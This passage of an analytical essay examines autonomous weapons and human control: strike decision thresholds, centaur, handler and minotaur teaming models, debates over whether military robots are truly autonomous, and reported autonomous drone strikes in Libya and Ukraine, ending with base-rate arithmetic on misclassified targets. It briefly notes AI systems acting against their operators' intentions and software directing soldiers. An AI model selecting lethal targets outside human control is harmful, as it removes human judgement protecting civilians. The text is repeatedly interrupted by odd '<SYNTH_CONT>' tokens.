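p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

Two officers with the same pictures and the same prediction can make different decisions. One who thinks the harm would be four times as great as the benefit needs p to be above 80 per cent, and would attack, while one who thinks it would be nineteen times as great needs p to be above 95 per cent, and would hold fire. This calculation is simplified, since the law of war does not let attackers freely trade the risk to civilians against military gain, but it shows why a prediction alone is not enough to decide whether to attack.

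Better software could make the officers' disagreement matter less, since both would attack if it were 97 per cent certain that the truck was a launcher. Judgement becomes more valuable mainly because easier prediction creates more decisions. Staff who could once study ten trucks a day might receive a thousand possible targets, and somebody has to decide which are worth attacking. Even if the officers were certain that the truck was a launcher, they would still have to decide whether to hit it on the morning when ceasefire talks begin.

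A supporter of autonomous weapons could accept all this and still leave the officer out of the attack by having people make the judgement beforehand, as in Arkin's ethical governor. Goldfarb and Lindsay show that someone has to judge, but not that they have to do it at the moment of firing. The best reason to wait until then is that the governor's necessity scores stay the same when a target's value changes.

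They also warn that commanders may lack good data and clear judgement in war, and that an enemy has good reason to attack both, for instance by feeding the software false pictures. They expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex organisations, and they foresee much uncertainty, friction and controversy rather than hyperwar's rapid contests between machines.

### Centaurs

In 2016 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, described a way of fighting that combines a person with a machine. He called it *centaur* warfighting, after the creature that is half man and half horse, and gave the human three roles.

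As an *essential operator*, the person does what the weapon cannot do alone. The operator of the drone over the road might recognise a vehicle that the software cannot identify through the dust. As a *moral agent*, the person decides whether using force is right, and might spare a tank whose crew are carrying their wounded away. As a *fail-safe*, the person stops an attack when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes, for example when the drone turns towards a bus.

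Distinguishing the human roles is useful because automation can replace one without replacing the others. Once software recognises vehicles well through dust, the weapon no longer needs a person as its essential operator, and a budget officer may conclude that it needs no person at all. But the software has not replaced the person as moral agent or fail-safe. That person still needs to see enough of the scene to judge it and to have a way to stop the weapon in time.

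These roles may also expose the operator to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how people may become morally "enmeshed" with the machines in their team, which could contribute to this injury. An operator who follows the software's advice and approves a mistaken strike may feel guilty about a decision that was only partly his.

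### When the person gets it wrong

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defended human judgement by describing one of his mistakes. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

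He thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He believes autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that a soldier tries to infer which from behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns.

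The episode supports his wish for better warnings more than his distrust of machine decisions. An experienced leader with good troops used his judgement and got it wrong, much as Arkin would expect of a tired man under fire. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for imagining a soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally, and Ramos's account shows how different a real soldier can be. But every report he received supported the same conclusion, so a machine with the same information might also have fired. It is harder to imagine a machine accepting responsibility afterwards, as he did, in a way that meant something to the people around him.

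### Handlers

Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, finds the centaur metaphor useful but thinks it suggests too close a union between human and machine. Unlike a centaur's legs, AI systems can carry out processes on their own, sometimes against the intentions of the people in charge. Many are also *opaque*, meaning nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Wood proposes that soldiers treat such systems roughly as handlers treat combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind either, but after long experience can often sense when it is about to misbehave.

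The human handler's work starts in training, well before battle, when the handler sees what data the system learns from and what mistakes it makes, and deliberately tries to trick or break it. In the field, the handler decides whether it is lawful and safe to "take off the leash", and must refuse if the risk to civilians is too great, even when an officer has ordered the mission. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has some say in retraining. Wood argues that the handler is responsible for what the system does because judging these risks is the handler's job.

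Wood acknowledges that software differs from dogs. A fault can spread through a network to every machine running the same program, and an enemy can corrupt the data that a system learns from. Soldiers may also grow too attached to their robots. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve his robot. Wood suggests that handlers get to know a particular program, which they can transfer to a new machine when the enemy destroys the old one.

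Software updates create another difficulty because a program, unlike a dog's temperament, can change overnight. A new version may fail in situations that the old one handled, and a handler relying on experience with the old version could misjudge it. Involving handlers in retraining would help, but that is hard to arrange if a company trains one program and sells it to an entire army.

The handler also controls less of the decision than Scharre's moral agent. Once released, the system may choose its own target, and the Pentagon would then classify it as an autonomous weapon. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (January 2026) likewise recommends that the Pentagon define human judgement across the whole engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Both proposals would improve the decision to use a weapon, but neither ensures that a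 person sees the ambulance.

### Minotaurs

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued in 2023 that future human-machine teams are more likely to be minotaurs than centaurs. The minotaur had a bull's head on a man's body, and in these teams a machine would make the decisions and people would carry them out. Computers have become good at many tasks that people find intellectually demanding, while robots still struggle to move through rubble. An army that wanted to combine the strengths of people and machines would therefore have software direct human soldiers in battle.

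The Defense Science Board's findings fit this prediction well. In 2012 its task force described opening a door as a major challenge for a ground robot, but considered planning software well suited to matching dozens of aircraft with dozens of targets. This complicates Cummings's scheme, in which skills are the easiest tasks to automate. Her proviso about uncertainty explains the difference, since a robot in a ruined house has poor information about the ground beneath it, while a planning program may have a clear list of aircraft. But this means machines may take over a general's work before a private's, leaving people with the physical tasks.

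A squad leader could receive an instruction through his headset to fire at a second-floor window, generated by software that has combined pictures from six drones. He can't see the pictures. If he pulls the trigger, a human is in the loop, but he has not chosen the target and has little basis for refusing. If he refuses and the software was right, someone in that room may kill his friends.

People who favour augmentation can reply that nobody has to build the team this way. Designers following the Board's framework would consider the commander's decisions as well as the squad leader's, and could have the software offer plans for people to choose from. Goldfarb and Lindsay would add that someone must tell a planning program what counts as success and what losses are acceptable. The squad leader could also see the pictures his order was based on, with time to question it.

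This reply shows that armed forces can avoid minotaurs, but they may still end up with them. A commander will find it hard to reject the software's plans if fewer soldiers die under them than under his own, and his approval may become a formality. Sparrow and Henschke predict what armies will do, while advocates of augmentation mostly recommend what armies should do, so both could be right.

### If the machines improve

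*Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warned that rapid technological change is a major problem for any rule based on the technology of the day. Arguments for augmentation have the same problem when they depend on what machines currently get wrong.

Cummings's argument for augmenting human skill is conditional. In 2017 she wrote that true expertise was beyond computers "for now", and cited a program that identified objects correctly only 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among some 22,000 categories. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so that figure is no longer a good reason to keep a person in charge. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) called for a ban on using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to control weapons until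 researchers can model and predict its *hallucinations*, the false outputs it presents as fact. She has also considered certifying weapons as an alternative to human control, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

Ramos makes the stronger claim that more data and computing power will not give machines judgement in close combat. A sharper sensor might resolve part of his example by showing whether the child by the road is holding a toy or a detonator. The child's intention is harder to establish, but soldiers have to guess at it as well. If trials showed that software was wrong about intentions less often than soldiers were, Ramos would need to argue that judgement involves more than identifying intentions correctly.

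Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better because it already assumes that machines will predict well. It would be weaker if software learned to predict what a commander would decide, since machines could then predict judgement too. This would be much harder than recognising trucks, because war offers few comparable decisions to learn from and commanders disagree about them. Software that accurately predicted a commander's choice would still lack her authority to make it.

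A sufficiently good weapon would not need a person to operate it, and would seldom need one to step in when it fails. The human role as moral agent doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Anyone who would keep a person in that role however good the machine becomes has to explain why a human decision matters even when the machine's decision would kill fewer civilians.

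## The case that no military robot is truly autonomous

A third group in the debate over replacing or augmenting soldiers argues that automating part of a task changes people's work and moves some of it to other people in other places, rather than removing people or simply making them faster or stronger. This group thinks the other two sides are wrong when they treat a task as something people either keep or hand over, as they tend to do. On this view, a drone that finds its own target still depends on programmers, planners, mechanics and intelligence staff, and calling it autonomous hides their role.

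### Seven myths about autonomy

Four researchers who study how people work with machines gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), a response to the Defense Science Board's 2012 report. They distinguished two everyday meanings of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to take care of oneself, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed them closely. The opposite error is over-trust, or letting a machine run freely in conditions it can't handle. A crew would be over-trusting a drone if they sent it to hunt tanks alone in snow when its software had learned only from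 summer pictures.

| Myth | Objection |
|---|---|
| Autonomy is a single thing | It involves at least self-sufficiency and self-directedness |
| Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning new machines | It is often unclear which of two machines is at the higher level, and the levels give designers little guidance |
| Autonomy is a component that engineers can install | It describes how a machine, its work and its situation fit together |
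| Autonomous systems are autonomous | No machine or person is competent at every task in every situation |
| Full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to collaborate | The most demanding uses have kept experts in crucial roles |
| Machines simply replace or multiply human effort | They change the work and the skills it takes |
| Full autonomy is possible and always desirable | It is barely possible, and more automation has costs of its own |

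A household thermostat can run the heating for years without help, but it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Whether it can work unaided therefore depends on the task and the place. Bradshaw and colleagues applied the same reasoning to people. A US Navy SEAL on a mission seems highly autonomous, yet he relies on his team, and the team relies on other units.

The comparison both supports and weakens the argument, because if even a SEAL isn't fully autonomous, the lack of full autonomy isn't special to robots. A SEAL depends on others but still decides whether to shoot a man in a doorway. A weapon might likewise depend on hundreds of people and still alone determine which vehicle it hits.

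The claim that automation changes human work matters more in practice. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, software gives the operator new things to keep track of, often at the wrong moment, even as it delivers the freed attention that designers often promise. An operator who has been out of the loop may also lack the context to make a decision that the software hands back. They also cite a *law of stretched systems*, under which people use any improvement to work faster or do more. If software halves the time it takes to study an hour of drone video, commanders will probably ask for more video instead of halving the number of analysts. *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, a follow-up by Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), illustrates the dangers with a US Army laboratory's review of cases in which Patriot air-defence missiles struck friendly forces.

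### Autonomy at sea

If this is right, machines that act independently in a laboratory should get more human supervision once people depend on them. David Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that this has happened repeatedly in the deep ocean, in aviation and in space. He told an audience at Google that year that any apparently autonomous machine has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful.

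Mindell joined a laboratory for deep-sea vehicles at Woods Hole, an American centre of ocean research. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues expected remotely operated robots to replace crewed submarines, and autonomous robots to replace the remotely operated ones. Their robot Jason was connected to the ship by a fibre-optic cable and had very little computing power. Mindell (2015) recalled in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* that even when Jason held its depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was making the corrections. A pilot, an engineer and a navigator ran the robot from a control room that might hold another ten or twenty people, who argued about what they were seeing.

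About twenty years later James Kinsey, a young engineer at the same laboratory, set out to build much more independent vehicles that could find hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the sea floor. He modelled how a vent's plume spreads through the water, so that a vehicle could pick up a faint trace of it and follow it to the source. But explorers can't define their task precisely in advance, and the ocean keeps changing. Kinsey came to think that everything he programmed into a vehicle was an assumption that might not hold in the next place, where people could see more than the software could detect. He also had trouble supervising the vehicles. If one suddenly headed south-west, he couldn't tell whether it had malfunctioned or was following its program.

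Oceanographers settled on a middle ground between remote control and full autonomy. An underwater vehicle surveys the sea floor and returns after a day or two to recharge and deliver its data. People study the data and send the vehicle out again, and they can communicate with it through acoustic signals while it is underwater. Some newer vehicles can switch between remote control and operating on their own.

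Mindell saw the same thing in a project for the US Navy's research office, where he helped develop a full-size cargo helicopter that could choose its own landing place. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan told the engineers that a ten-ton uncrewed helicopter coming at them at 100 knots would be terrifying. The engineers therefore let the marine on the ground give the helicopter a few simple commands, such as to circle, go away or pick another spot.

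In these cases, engineers restored human control when the people on the spot wanted it and had time to use it. Weapons differ in three ways. Kinsey observed that people like to know where their expensive equipment is, but that is a poor reason to supervise a cheap drone designed to explode. Nobody was trying to jam his signals, as an enemy might jam a weapon's. And unlike the marines, who could demand a way to turn the helicopter back, a weapon's targets have no say in how it is controlled.

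Mindell's history also led him to predict that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, according to MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015). Since then Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Most cars still have drivers, so he may yet be right. But the taxis are evidence against any general rule that machines become less autonomous when they leave the laboratory. Waymo's staff can advise a car remotely when its software cannot interpret a situation, and a defender of Mindell's theory could call them the wrapper of human control. If a few remote staff are enough to count as human control, though, it is hard to imagine a machine that would refute the theory.

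### The people behind the software

Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argued in *Digital Targeting* (2024) that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data and find targets, and much less to make weapons act alone. His main example is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose headquarters staff moved to Wiesbaden, Germany, in 2022 to support Ukraine.

The corps helped Ukraine find Russian targets by combining satellite pictures, intercepted messages and posts on social media. To do this, its commander set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians and hired a former chief data officer from the oil company Exxon. The corps still couldn't manage the data by itself, and it relied on Palantir, an American software company, to develop the targeting software. King thinks the corps may have helped locate Valery Gerasimov, Russia's most senior general, before a Ukrainian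 strike on a headquarters near Izyum in May 2022. Much of the work is still secret, so he had to reconstruct it partly from press reports.

King's other case is less useful because we can learn little about AI from it. In 2020 a British Army brigade used health records, maps and traces of the virus in waste water to decide where to put Covid testing sites in Liverpool. King compares this with hunting insurgents, but he acknowledges that the brigade didn't routinely use machine learning.

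In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) also criticised scholars for underestimating how much autonomous drone swarms would depend on other weapon systems. In *Digital Targeting*, he added that such swarms would need intelligence from the kind of organisation he described. If so, many people, some of them civilians, share control over a strike. For example, an engineer who changes how the software ranks possible targets may affect which buildings an army hits. King considers the role of private companies in this work a more pressing ethical problem than the possibility that machines will take over.

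But an organisation can be full of people without any of them judging a particular attack. *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) reports figures from Gaza that Amer Alnajar cites against King in a review. One Israeli system, the Gospel, raised the number of targets from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day. Another, Lavender, raised it to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male. At that rate, one officer could check a day's targets in less than two and a half hours. King holds that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar accepts this but replies that choosing to defer is different from meaningful oversight. I think Alnajar is right, because an officer who checks only a person's sex has not considered whether that person is a fighter.

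### Would anyone buy a weapon they couldn't control?

In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, a 2013 article in the Royal Air Force's journal, Wing Commander Guy Edwards argued that truly autonomous weapons have no market. He supported military robots and was writing in a personal capacity. He defined an autonomous entity as one that sets its own rules. By that definition, a machine that a person has programmed, given a mission or sent into battle can never be autonomous, and he preferred to call such machines highly automated.

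This part of his argument is true by definition, and it would mean that soldiers aren't autonomous either, since armies train them, give them missions and send them into battle. Edwards also argues from how armed forces behave. He found it impossible to imagine one wanting a weapon at the top of the ten-level scale of automation, because commanders would not want to field something they had no control over. That is plausible, since a general can't plan an offensive around aircraft that might not follow the plan, or honour a ceasefire if they won't stop attacking.

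However, commanders buy some weapons that they can't control after launch. Mindell described landmines as autonomous weapons "without a lot of discrimination". A more sophisticated example is the Brimstone, a missile that Britain is thought to have supplied to Ukraine. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London research institute, explained that the missile's first version can find and destroy tanks or other vehicles within a target grid assigned by its operators. An army may be content to control only where and when such a missile searches for targets.

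Edwards liked the idea of a person approving each use of a lethal weapon, but thought it might be unworkable where decisions must be made very quickly. He thought people would more likely oversee the system by setting its parameters. He also warned that when several software agents work on a problem together, nobody may be able to predict the result. A commander could therefore insist on control and discover only in battle that he did not have it.

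### Who chose the tank?

The case that no military robot is truly autonomous is strongest if autonomy means choosing one's own ends. Nobody has produced a military robot that does this, and Edwards gives a good reason why no armed force would order one. The case is weaker if autonomy means coping with unforeseen situations. Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to remain much narrower than people "for the foreseeable future", but they wrote that in 2013, and software can learn to handle more situations.

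The case that no military robot is truly autonomous is weakest against weapons that select targets without further intervention. Suppose an officer launches a missile like Brimstone into the same grid on two mornings, with the same settings. On the first morning it hits one tank, and on the second it hits a different tank that has since parked there. The officer made the same decision both times, so her decision can't explain why the missile hit different tanks.

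A defender of the human-control view could answer that artillery officers don't choose individual victims either. An officer who shells a wood may not know which soldiers are in it, and nobody calls the shells autonomous. But the shells land roughly where he aimed them, whoever is there, while the missile goes to whatever its software classifies as a tank. If the software misclassifies a school bus in a far corner of the grid, the missile may fly to a place the officer would never have shelled.

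People design the missile and decide to launch it, and both decisions matter morally, but neither one selects the particular target. Mindell asks where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. Those questions are more useful here than deciding whether the missile is autonomous. In this case, an officer set a grid before launch, and nobody looked at the tank.

### What would count against this view

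If every trace of human design counts as control, no evidence could refute the claim that no military robot is truly autonomous. Supporters of the claim can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

A weapon that dropped its assigned mission, adopted one that nobody had given it, and pursued it competently would be strong evidence against the claim about ends. A missile that flew off course wouldn't be, because it would have malfunctioned rather than chosen a new mission. If an armed force learned what the weapon had done and ordered more, Edwards's argument about buyers would fail too.

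To test whether robots can cope alone, outsiders would have to invent situations the designers haven't seen. The robots would have to handle them about as well as trained soldiers do, with no help from a distant control room. To find out whether automation removes human work, researchers could count everyone who works on a fixed number of missions, including the mechanics, analysts and contractors, before and after an army automates them. The number would have to be fixed because the army might otherwise use the labour it saved to fly more missions. If nearly all the jobs vanished and no new ones appeared, Bradshaw and colleagues would be wrong.

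King's claim is the easiest to check against later wars, since his Ukrainian case dates from 2022. The claim would be out of date if most strikes came from weapons that selected their own targets, even if thousands of people still supplied those weapons with data.

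## What military robots have done without a human in control

In most strikes in Ukraine, a person still picks the target, as one would expect if King is right. A few reported attacks there, and one in Libya, may have involved less human control, but outsiders have little evidence to examine for the attacks with the least. The best-documented trials took place in the air, with a pilot in the cockpit or an operator approving the shot.

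### Combat aircraft

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat with guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, had learned by trial and error in a vast number of simulated fights. It then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five rounds.

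The contest suited the software. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position and speed, which a pilot has to judge by eye. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The enemy was the only other aircraft, so the program did not have to identify its target.

DARPA next put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that computers can fly. In April 2024 DARPA and the US Air Force disclosed that the X-62A had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. The flights showed that software could manoeuvre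 well in a real aircraft, not only in a simulator, but they did not test whether it could decide what to shoot at.

Uncrewed jets have since fired missiles, with people approving the shots. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a target drone over Australia. An operator aboard a crewed radar aircraft supervised it and authorised the attack. The US Air Force plans to divide the work similarly between people and the uncrewed jets that will accompany its fighters. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the programme can automate more of the sensing and coordination while people still make the final decision to use force.

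Ukraine has taken a comparable approach in combat. Its defence ministry reported in June 2026 that new interceptor drones could by themselves carry out much of an attack on a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone. The operator selects the Shahed and gives the order, and the interceptor then steers itself to the target (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon's directive would class the interceptor as semi-autonomous. A Shahed is an unusually easy target to judge, because it has nobody aboard and Ukraine closed its skies to airliners in 2022.

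A successful attack doesn't show whether a person or software was steering. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, has credited its Lancet drones with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a person's work, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, although hitting such fast targets might suggest that software handled the final approach.

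### Robots on the ground

Russia sent the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, to Syria in 2018. A researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute later described its problems at a military conference. Operators were supposed to control it from several kilometres away, but among buildings the radio link reached only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The robot's sensors had a shorter range than its designers had promised, and it could not fire accurately while moving.

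People drove the Uran-9 remotely, so these failures show how little a remotely controlled robot can do when the link fails. They are not evidence that autonomous ground robots cannot work.

Ukraine has had far more success. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that its forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, for the first time in the war. The Russian troops surrendered, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026). Zelenskyy added that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Monthly missions rose from roughly 2,900 in November 2025 to more than 9,000 in March, according to defence ministry figures in CounterVortex's *Ukrainian robots break through Russian lines*.

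People probably controlled most of those missions remotely. Zelenskyy's total doesn't separate remotely driven robots from autonomous ones, so the exact share is unknown. CounterVortex cites unnamed military analysts who think the robots are mostly remotely controlled, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

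Most of the missions were not attacks, either. Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the armed forces, said in July that only "a very small number" of its machines were in combat roles, compared with those carrying supplies. Its co-founder expected that to change (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The 22,000 missions are therefore good evidence that robots can replace soldiers on dangerous roads, but they provide almost no evidence about whether robots can choose targets.

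Even the armed robots seem to extend what an operator can do. One Ukrainian company has added software that helps operators notice enemy soldiers at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. In January three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted robot near the town of Lyman. A person watching through its camera could recognise that they were surrendering, but Cummings warned that targeting software might classify a man with a white flag the same way as any other fighter.

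Ground robots are less autonomous than aircraft, partly because the ground is harder to cross. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) contrasts them with driverless taxis, which have traffic laws and road markings to follow. A battlefield robot needs a lot of computing power to navigate broken ground. An onboard computer makes the robot more expensive and complex, but a remote one requires a link that the enemy can attack.

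### Libya in 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge to its target. A United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote in 2021 that government forces had used such weapons in 2020, as fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated. The panel said the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

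The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, without saying that it had killed anyone on its own or giving evidence that anyone had used its autonomous mode in a particular attack. The same passage mentioned remotely controlled drones that had also struck the retreating convoys. Many news reports nevertheless took it to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone does not attack unless an operator presses a button. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Главком, treats the autonomous use as possible and notes that nobody confirmed any deaths from it.

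### The test near Bakhmut

A more explicit claim came from Ukraine in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about an experiment roughly two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres to a chosen stretch of the front, switched to what he called Terminator mode and began looking for targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody could see through the drones' cameras or call them back.

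Afterwards, operators sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and these found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

His account is specific, but he said he was not there, according to Шподарева (2026) in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. Главком adds that no video of the attack exists, and Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. The piloted drones could have shown that the soldiers were dead, but not necessarily which weapon had killed them, and both armies were fighting over that ground. A drone maker also has a commercial reason to impress people. But he was describing something that Ukraine's rules forbid, and it would be odd to invent that at an event organised by a Ukrainian embassy.

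Even if every detail is right, the result is hard to assess. Two soldiers and a truck do not account for all ten drones, some of which may have found nothing, missed, or hit a target that another drone had already destroyed. According to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, it is also unclear how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and hitting targets. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely. Poor results could explain that, but so could the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

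On his account, the quadcopters were plainly autonomous weapons, because people chose the area and the time but software chose whom to attack. The drones were supposed to kill everything they found, so the software didn't have to distinguish soldiers from farmers. The unit had to do that in advance, by choosing a place where it believed there were only Russian soldiers.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

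Russia had also been experimenting with drones that choose targets. CSIS describes the V2U, a small attack drone with a computer that can search for vehicles, buildings and people. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' decision, but an operator may have seen the people and redirected the drones, since V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems for a mobile-phone network. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so they are much better evidence of autonomy.

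The clearest case so far is a strike on the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia produces in large numbers, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and concluded that software had chosen the drone's final target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the investigators' clues. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers from the American company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The module from the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, according to Ukrainian officials. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed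 which kinds of object the drone would attack.

The missing antennas show only that nobody could steer the drone by radio. A drone without an antenna could still fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The code matters more because it is the evidence that the drone looked for a target when it arrived.

That evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The finding is still far better supported than the Bakhmut claim, because someone outside the Ukrainian government has examined the hardware it is based on.

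Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software was apparently meant to find a target there, probably the propane tanks. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The three people died because the drone could not fly over a building, not because its software chose them as targets. A drone without target recognition might also have hit the building. The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting causing civilian deaths. That description fits the evidence, provided it isn't taken to mean that the drone identified the three civilians and attacked them.

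Whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as many headlines said, depends on what counts as the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is accurate if they told the drone to find propane tanks. But they also chose the station. If the station was the target, the software only picked the point to hit, much as an anti-ship missile might aim for the middle of a ship that an officer has selected. Under the Pentagon's directive, the Molniya could then count as semi-autonomous, because the tanks at one station are arguably a specific group of targets. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the quadcopters near Bakhmut had much more freedom.

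Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had recently tested a weapon system that selects its own targets, using it against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware mentions the 2024 killings in the same sentence as this test, but it is unclear whether Fedorov was confirming the killings or the article was repeating the earlier claim.

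### What hitting a target shows about judging one

Video of a successful strike shows that a drone can find and reach a truck. The rule of distinction also requires the drone to avoid attacking civilian trucks, and the video cannot show how often it does that. The same drone might hit every military truck on a road and many of the civilian ones as well.

Even very accurate software can have this problem when military vehicles are rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 1 in 50 is military. A program classifies each vehicle from the air and is right 95 per cent of the time for both military and civilian vehicles.

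| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as military | 19 | 49 | 68 |

The program finds 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It also flags 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles, which comes to 49 because there are so many of them. Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, about 28 per cent, are military, so a drone that attacked every flagged vehicle would hit a civilian one more than seven times in ten.

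In general, if b is the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of military vehicles that the program flags, and f the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged vehicles that are military = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The probability here is 0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or about 28 per cent. Neither of the two officers considering the truck under the trees would fire, because even the bolder one needed 80 per cent.

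If half the vehicles on the road were military, 95 per cent of those the program flagged would be too. The program would be no better at telling them apart, but there would be fewer civilian vehicles for it to misidentify. This is why the choice of area mattered so much near Bakhmut, and why a drone that performs well at the front might endanger civilians on a road 50 kilometres behind it.

For 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles to be military on the road with 1 military vehicle in 50, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 of the 980 civilian vehicles. It would have to be right about civilian vehicles roughly 99.9 per cent of the time. Checking the 68 flagged vehicles again could help. If the program's mistakes were independent, the second check would flag about 18 military vehicles and 2 or 3 civilian ones, so nearly nine in ten would be military. But its mistakes are unlikely to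 be independent. If the program mistakes a bakery van for a military vehicle because of its shape, it will probably make the same mistake with another picture of the van.

The example shows that an accuracy score means little without knowing what else is on the road. It does not by itself favour human judgement, because the same arithmetic would apply to a human operator who was right 95 per cent of the time. An operator might use different information, such as the fact that the van stops in the village every morning, but software could use that too if somebody gave it the data.

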